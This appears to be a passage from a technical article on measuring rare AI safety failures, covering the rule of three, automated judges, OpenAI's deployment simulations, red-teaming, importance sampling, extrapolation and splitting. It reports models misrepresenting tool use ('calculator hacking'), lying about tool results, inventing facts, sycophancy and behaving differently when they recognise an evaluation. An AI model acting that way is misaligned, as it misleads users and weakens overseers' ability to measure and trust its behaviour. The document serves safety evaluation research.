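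An average does limit the failure rate if scores have a maximum. Suppose no answer scores above $M$ and every failure scores $s$ or less. The average reward $\bar r$ is then at most $Fs + (1-F)M$, which gives

$$F \le \frac{M - \bar r}{M - s}.$$

If the maximum reward is 1.2, an average of 1.1954 means that at most one answer in a thousand is dangerous, which is true of both policies. To guarantee a rate of one in a million, the average would have to be within 0.0000046 of the maximum, so nearly every ordinary answer would have to be perfect. The bound also assumes that the reward model scores every failure low. If it overrates some failures, a policy can raise its average by producing more of them.

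### What a clean test proves

Counting failures directly avoids this problem but requires very large tests. If the failure rate is $F$ and a test has $n$ independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-F)^n$. Policy A would show no failures in 37% of 1,000-conversation tests.

To get an upper bound from a clean test, look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

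$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \log(1-F) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $F$ is small, $\log(1-F)$ is approximately $-F$, so

$$F \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, the chance of a clean test would be less than 5%. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$, because that probability also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before the test.

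Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, make the same calculation for their sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For an assistant with ten million conversations a day, the rule gives these bounds:

| Conversations tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it still allows |
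|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A clean test of 1,000 conversations doesn't even rule out the assistant's starting rate of 10,000 failures a day. The assistant has a good chance of passing a test only if its true failure rate is much lower than the upper bound a clean result would set. A test of three million conversations would come back clean only 5% of the time if the assistant failed ten times a day, and about 74% of the time if it failed once a day. A single failure in a test of $n$ conversations raises the upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

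The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real traffic. Suppose all the assistant's failures come from 1% of prompts, on which one answer in ten is bad, so that it fails 10,000 times a day. A team picks 100 prompts at random from its traffic and draws 1,000 answers to each. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts is risky, in which case all 100,000 answers will probably be clean. Applying the rule with $n = 100{,}000$ would then give a bound of 300 failures a day, far below the actual 10,000. Because the team has tested only 100 prompts, it can conclude only that no more than about 3% of prompts are risky. To measure the overall rate, it should draw one answer to each of 100,000 different prompts.

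The results also stop being independent if developers fix each failure they find and rerun the same prompts until none fails. The final clean result then gives little evidence about how the assistant handles other prompts. Developers need a fresh sample of prompts to use the rule again.

### Mistakes by the judge

Nobody can read three million answers, so a test of that size needs an automatic judge. Let $s$ now stand for the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $a$ for the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is

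$$f = sF + a(1-F).$$

Suppose the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless answers, which would be very good for a classifier. If the true failure rate is one in a million, then among a million answers the judge flags one real failure and about 1,000 harmless answers. Developers who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a rate of one in a thousand and conclude that training had not helped.

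In principle they could subtract the false alarms, since rearranging the formula gives

$$F = \frac{f - a}{s - a}.$$

But they would have to know the false-alarm rate to within much less than one in a million. Even if they measured it on a billion answers they knew were harmless, the standard error would be one in a million, as large as the failure rate they wanted to estimate.

Having people read the flagged answers is more practical. At three minutes each, 1,001 answers take about 50 hours, which a team can manage. The reviewers also have to be very accurate, because if they wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, they will report about ten false failures alongside the real one.

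Reviewing the answers that a judge flags doesn't recover the failures it missed. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials with no detected failures doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. For a system that gives 10 million answers a day, 100,000 such trials can't rule out up to 600 failures a day, instead of 300. If the judge never detects a particular kind of failure, such as a wrong dose in a well-written answer, a test of any size will find none.

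When developers compare two models, false positives largely cancel out if their rate is the same for both models, but not if it differs. On a sample resembling real traffic, GPT-5.5 appeared to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI thought that differences in false positives might explain the changes on this test and planned to investigate.

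A judge may also favour models like itself. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge answers from 15 models made by four companies, and acknowledged that it might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. So the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 also comes from OpenAI and could share the same bias.

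### The reward model as its own judge

The reward model used in training is the worst choice of judge for the trained policy. Training leads the policy to produce more of the bad outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, and a judge that makes the same mistakes counts these failures as successes.

In the earlier example of an overrated falsehood, weakening the penalty from β = 0.5 to β = 0.25 raised the assistant's failures from 56 a day to 3,000. A judge that used the reward model's scores would count only the failures that the model scored correctly, so it would report that failures fell from one a day to almost none. Testing more answers wouldn't reveal the error. The larger RePULSe experiments had the same limitation.

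A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is only a slightly better judge, because it probably learned many of the same mistakes. The judge should use different evidence. For instance, a program can check whether an agent made a forbidden tool call, and a pharmacist can check a sample of doses without seeing the reward model's scores.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has made what is probably the strongest attempt so far to count failures before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how a new model will behave by having it continue conversations that users held with an older one.

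The researchers sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations, delete everything after each sampled message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit then searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each known kind, the researchers settle on a grading prompt and use the share of flagged answers as their forecast. After the release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

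This design gives each kind of request about the weight it has in real use and spreads the test over many conversations instead of generating many answers to a few prompts. It includes only one new answer per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, requests from other companies' software, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the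 measured rates apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of misconduct, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 graded models from its own family, so it may have missed some of the failures it shares with them. A grading error that was the same before and after release would also leave the forecast looking accurate, since both rates depend on GPT-5's grades.

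### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 pairs of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. With a range that wide, any forecast that separates common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour will correlate well with the observed rates. Based on the paper's published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

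Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared their simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

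These percentages stand for 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for Challenging Prompts. Three of the 13 cases involved extremism, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation was right in all five cases in which only one method was right, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good. This is moderately good evidence that the simulation predicts the direction of change better, though some of the underlying counts are tiny. For example, a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is about two cases in a sample of 200,000.

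The simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates did. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error under the planned scoring rule was no lower (p = 0.66). The paper points out that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, reusing the old rate is by definition off by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine.

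The scoring rule also gives most of its weight to common misbehaviour. Invented facts, at 322 per 100,000, affected the result about 70 times as much as extremism, at 4.6 per 100,000. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the method helps with the rarest categories.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers published them before seeing the outcome. According to the paper's appendix, however, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved its software and registered new ones about six weeks later, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, it found and corrected two errors that had both favoured the simulation. The comparison with the previous model's rates was not significant in any version. After the corrections, the simulation's rate estimates were still more accurate than those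 from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count that as a confirmatory result.

### The largest miss

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. For the invented assistant, the same error would mean expecting 170 cases a day and getting 3,520.

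To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again and compared the new answers with the originals. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had reproduced the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their separate software for generating answers was the main cause, and say they have since fixed it.

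Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. The team tested using a second language model to simulate the tools on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. This model had access to the original record, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses. Another model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of this help.

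Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own records into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the runs from every traditional evaluation. An evaluation can overstate a failure rate as well as understate it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that met a warning or restriction during a long task, and all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a wrong description shifted its results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

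### Failures too rare for the sample

The rule of three applies however realistic the simulation is. Williams and colleagues state that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. On the invented assistant, that failure would happen about once a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day.

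The limit is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought to track. The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred at a rate above about 0.003%, or roughly 290 times a day on the assistant. This is nearly seven times the limit that the rule of three would give, because the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

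The only evidence that the audit can find new failures is that it would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, had OpenAI been using it then. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare failure.

Outside researchers don't have access to recent private conversations, so they can only run a weaker version of the simulation. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, estimates from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

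Rates below these limits need methods other than counting failures in ordinary traffic.

### What red-teaming adds

Red-teaming can find failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss, because a red-teamer who thinks of the right request may need only a few attempts.

But the success rate of those attempts isn't the failure rate. In the formula $F = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)$, red-teaming estimates $q(x)$ for the prompts testers tried, but doesn't measure $P(x)$, each prompt's share of traffic.

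The results for GPT-5.4 in Williams and colleagues' paper show that no fixed conversion connects the two rates. Challenging Prompts consists of selected user prompts, not fresh attacks, but it has the same problem:

| Category | Unsafe answers on Challenging Prompts | Observed in real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
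| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Graphic violence was more than twice as common as sexual content on the selected prompts, but an eighth as common in real use. Changes in test results over time can also mislead. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 4.1% to 2.1% on Challenging Prompts, while its rate in real use rose from 19.7 to 24.9 per 100,000.

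Companies now use AI agents for some of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of its three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring of training and deployment. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. The rule of three also can't turn an audit that finds nothing into an upper bound on the failure rate, because the auditors don't sample their attempts at random from real traffic.

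Developers can sometimes supply the missing number themselves. Once red-teamers have found a request that causes harm, developers can search past conversations for similar ones and multiply their share of traffic by the measured chance of failure. For the assistant, a hundred matches a day with a 10% failure rate would give ten failures a day. The estimate leaves out harmful requests the search missed, and it will be too low if the request becomes popular after somebody publishes it.

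## Estimating failure rates too small to count

With a single greedy answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the five models that Angell and colleagues tested looked much safer than they did after 10,000 answers to each:

| Model | Harmful when asked once (%) | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
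| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when asked once, but ten points separate them after 10,000 answers.

This test took more than three million answers per model. Even so, a request that never produced a harmful answer could have a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, by the rule of three. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% would take around 100 million answers to a single prompt. Estimating such rates from fewer answers is possible but requires extra assumptions about the model or its prompts.

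### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that fails often, then corrects for the difference. With $\pi$ for the assistant's policy as before, write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the failure-prone model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge calls the answer undesirable and 0 otherwise. The probability of an undesirable answer to this prompt is

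$$q(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, h(y) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, h(y).$$

The second sum is an average over the failure-prone model's answers. The software can therefore draw $k$ answers from that model and calculate

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

The ratio is the answer's weight. If the failure-prone model can produce every undesirable answer that the assistant can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true rate over many repetitions.

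Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice about bleach once in a million answers, and the failure-prone model gives it once in ten. If the ratio of the two models' probabilities is the same for every dangerous answer, each has a weight of 0.00001. A thousand draws from the failure-prone model would contain about 100 dangerous answers, and the estimate of the assistant's rate would be 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its standard error would be about 10% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 110 million answers to be as precise.

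An ideal failure-prone model would give only undesirable answers, in the same proportions as the assistant gives them. Every answer's weight would then equal the true failure rate, so one answer would be enough to estimate it. But constructing this model exactly requires already knowing the rate.

The method becomes unreliable when the failure-prone model prefers different failures from the assistant's. Suppose the assistant gives two kinds of bad answer to a medical question:

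| Kind of bad answer | Assistant's rate | Failure-prone model's rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly reckless advice | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000002 |
| Fluent answer with a wrong dose | 8 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 |

A sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no wrong dose, in which case the estimate is about two in ten million, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1% of samples, one wrong dose usually makes the estimate about 80 times too high. The average over many samples is correct, but a developer who takes one sample will almost certainly underestimate the risk. The developer can't detect the error from that sample, because all the weights in it are the same.

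Long answers make this problem worse. An answer's weight is the product of its per-token ratios, so a ratio of 1.02 at each of 300 tokens gives a weight of about 380.

Angell and colleagues built their failure-prone model by modifying a copy of the model under test, then kept it close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities. They could also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio of the two models' probabilities exactly 1 for every later token. This can still produce many harmful answers, because safety training mostly affects an answer's first few tokens. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to modify the copy, how much to blend and when to switch.

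The researchers' estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which the researchers tested on two models with 20 leading questions for each trait. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

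The saving is much smaller than in the bleach example, partly because the researchers could only check rates that ordinary sampling can measure. They left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harm, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. The estimates from ordinary sampling were also rough. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

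The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the judge still has to recognise every kind of failure. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. In principle the formula extends to longer conversations, but the developers would need a simulated user to write the user's side.

### How much the wording matters

Estimates that need less computation made it practical to test how rewording a request affects the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without asking it to defeat the models' safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure rate rose from five in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording.

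Ordinary sampling confirmed that some rewordings were much riskier. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, and these percentages of the requests produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 64 |

The paper calls the rewordings generally equivalent to the originals, but some were milder. For example, a question about how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught became one about physically confronting him and avoiding detection. Part of the increase may therefore come from a change in the request. The table also compares the original with the worst of 25 attempts, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical rewording.

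Still, a failure rate measured with one wording of a request can be far from the rate across all wordings. Suppose users phrase a request in 25 equally common ways, and the assistant fails 1.5 times in a thousand on one wording and almost never on the others. The overall failure rate is then six in 100,000, but a tester who tries one wording at random has a 96% chance of measuring a rate near zero.

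### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The assistant's developers could estimate the overall failure rate by picking 1,000 prompts at random from their traffic, estimating $q(x)$ for each and taking the average. This works well if the risk is spread evenly. But if all the failures come from a hundred unusual conversations a day, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, in which case the average would be close to zero.

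Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from the worst ones in a small sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the risk that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. In a deployment with $n$ prompts, this is roughly the risk of the worst one. The researchers convert each prompt's risk $q$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log q),$$

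which increases with the risk. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx b - a\psi.$$

Setting the probability to $1/n$ gives $\psi = (b + \log n)/a$. Converting this score back to a risk gives

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-1/a}, \qquad C = e^{-b/a}.$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same fraction. The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

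For example, suppose the developers measure 1,000 prompts and find that one in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Risk of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
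| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | forecast |

The assistant would fail about one time in six on the worst of its ten million daily prompts. This forecast depends heavily on the measurements. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a measured risk of one in 100,000 instead, the forecast for the worst in ten million would fall to 0.4%.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

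For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

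The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated 72% of the time. Developers deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, which software can calculate in a single pass through the network, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and by an average of 17 percentage points. An error of that many percentage points means that many of the worst prompts had high failure rates, so this test provides little evidence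 about forecasts of very small ones.

The researchers also forecast the total risk from drawing one answer to every prompt. They found that the total could be high even when no single prompt was very risky, because many small risks add up. With 1,000 sampled prompts, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 20.

The method assumes that the pattern among the worst sampled prompts continues in the larger deployment, so it fails if some other kind of prompt causes the failures. In the earlier example, the hundred unusual conversations are one in 100,000 of the assistant's traffic, and a line through the worst of 1,000 ordinary prompts contains no information about them. In the paper, the sample and the deployment use the same source of prompts by design, and the forecasts cover at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to ten million would take four.

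Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could supply the risks this method needs. They tried something similar with their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this test was easier because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

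### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose each answer has a severity score $r$, and choose increasing thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_m$. An answer can't pass the last threshold without passing all the others, so

$$P(r \ge \tau_m) = P(r \ge \tau_1) \prod_{j=2}^{m} P(r \ge \tau_j \mid r \ge \tau_{j-1}).$$

Statisticians call this method splitting. If each probability on the right is one in ten, six of them multiply to one in a million, and a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate each one.

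Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce a version called RARETRAP. They used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which can waste a lot of computing power. One test asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would generate at least 20,000 tokens:

1. The software generated 1,000 random prompts and found the length that the longest tenth of the answers reached, which was 878 tokens.
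2. It kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that took the answer below 878 tokens. Another rule kept the changes faithful to the original distribution of prompts.
3. It repeated this with the longest tenth of the new set, which reached 1,719 tokens, and again with the next, which reached 8,118.
4. In the final set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

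The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling of the same number would have found about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

RARETRAP needs only the text of the answers, so outsiders can use it on models whose weights are secret. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached the 20,000-token limit on about 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all these cases, its hidden reasoning used all the tokens and the user would have seen no answer.

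To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four settings and compared the results with ordinary sampling. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

Splitting works best when small changes to a prompt can lead gradually from mild failures to severe ones. It works well for overlong answers, because there are many possible lengths between a short answer and an endless one. A judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" provides no intermediate thresholds. Even with a graded score, splitting may miss severe failures if the prompts that cause them are unlike those that cause milder ones, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

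These results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because RARETRAP turns random numbers into 40 tokens from a second language model's vocabulary, and the resulting text doesn't represent what users type. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73% of these prompts. The failure rate also depends on which second model supplies the vocabulary. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models produced excessively long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's.

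Eshra and colleagues state that their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts. To estimate the assistant's failure rate, its developers would need a way to alter real prompts without changing the mixture found in their traffic, and it isn't clear how they would do this.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

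All these methods estimate a failure rate from answers or their probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also try to estimate a rate without finding an example of the failure. They use activations, the numbers a network computes internally before it produces a token.

The last vector of activations determines which token the network considers most probable. The researchers collect this vector for $n$ random prompts and split each one into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are uncorrelated across the sample. They then combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $n^2$ artificial vectors, and calculate the share that would produce the target token:

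$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n^2}\, \#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces the target token}\}.$$

Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is unusually large once in a thousand prompts. If the parts are independent, both are large once in a million prompts. A sample of 65,536 prompts would probably contain no example, but it would contain about 66 large values of each part. Pairing every sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. About 4,300 of these produce the token, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

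The method assumes the two parts are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated. If $b$ were large in one in ten of the cases where $a$ is large, the true rate would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be 100 times too low. If the two were never large together, the true rate would be zero.

Wu and Hilton tested this on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They counted a failure when a chosen token became the most probable next token. Each prompt was a string of tokens drawn independently, for instance from English words or Python code. They used about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model.

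Activation extrapolation did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling over prompts. The researchers remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the failure, and returns zero if it finds none. Developers could also train a model to lower the activation-based estimate, which could reduce a failure without first finding an example of it.

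The researchers helped all the methods in the comparison by adjusting their estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the known true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that developers wouldn't have those rates, since the method is supposed to find them.

Parulekar and Liu found that extrapolation tended to overestimate the rarest rates. They attribute this to large outliers in the activations, which make the two parts dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Their alternative applies splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. It fits a distribution to the sampled activations and moves towards the target token in stages. This avoids assuming independence, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the distribution fits the activations.

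The ranking of the two methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When both were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, the original method could do better because its mistakes were mostly overestimates. Under Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4.

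These experiments estimated much lower rates than the others, but only for a much simpler kind of failure. Whether an assistant's answer is dangerous usually depends on hundreds of tokens, so it can't be determined from a single vector of activations.

### Bounds with a guarantee

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee that the true rate is above or below some number. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a single prompt, but only in one direction.

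The method relies on software that can calculate the exact probability of a model giving any particular answer. If a search finds three harmful answers with probabilities of 30, 10 and 5 in 100 million, the total failure rate is at least 45 in 100 million, because any harmful answers the search missed would add to it.

The search builds answers one token at a time and favours continuations that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever comes next, so once the judge flags a partial answer, the software can add its probability to the total and stop extending it. If the activations predict harm poorly, the search misses more harmful answers and the lower bound is weaker but still valid.

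The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds with 95% confidence. The researchers allowed each method only 1,000 tokens, which left a very wide gap between the two bounds. These are results for one harmful request to each of two models at temperature 1:

| Model | Guaranteed lower bound | Upper bound from ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | 2 in 100 trillion | 26.4% |

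If the assistant behaved like the Llama model and all ten million of its daily conversations contained the Llama request, it would fail between four and 520,000 times a day under these bounds. At the same volume, the lower bound for Phi-4 would be about one failure every 12,000 years.

Each experiment took about an hour on an H100 graphics processor and covered several sampling settings. A longer search can only raise the lower bound. Lowering the upper bound requires more ordinary samples, with the same limits as before. The method can therefore disprove a claim that a model is safe on some prompt, but can't prove it.

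The guarantee also depends on the judge. In most of the experiments, the judge was a short list of words, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful, so even a refusal that mentioned a listed word would count. Nazeri and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies to how often the model uses those words, which may differ from how often it gives harmful help.

### What each method can tell the assistant's developers

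The developers would probably do best to start with importance sampling on prompts drawn from real traffic, because they have the weights and already know what users ask. They could check its estimates on the more common failures, where ordinary sampling still works, and use extrapolation to look for signs of much riskier prompts outside the sample. Even with both steps, they could miss failures that the failure-prone model rarely produces or kinds of prompts absent from the sample.

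The published tests compare as follows:

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Smallest rate tested | Does the result apply to real traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 checked against ordinary sampling; far lower estimates unchecked | Only if the prompts are a sample of that traffic; the tests used benchmark requests and rewordings |
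| Extrapolation from the worst prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts, after measuring the risk of each | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | The worst prompt in 90,000 | Yes, if the sample comes from the same traffic and the pattern continues; the tests used generated prompts |
| Splitting (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | Answers only | About 2 in 10,000 | No, because the prompts are artificial |
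| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Prompts | Internal activations | 1 in a billion, for single tokens from very small models | No, because the prompts are random strings of tokens |
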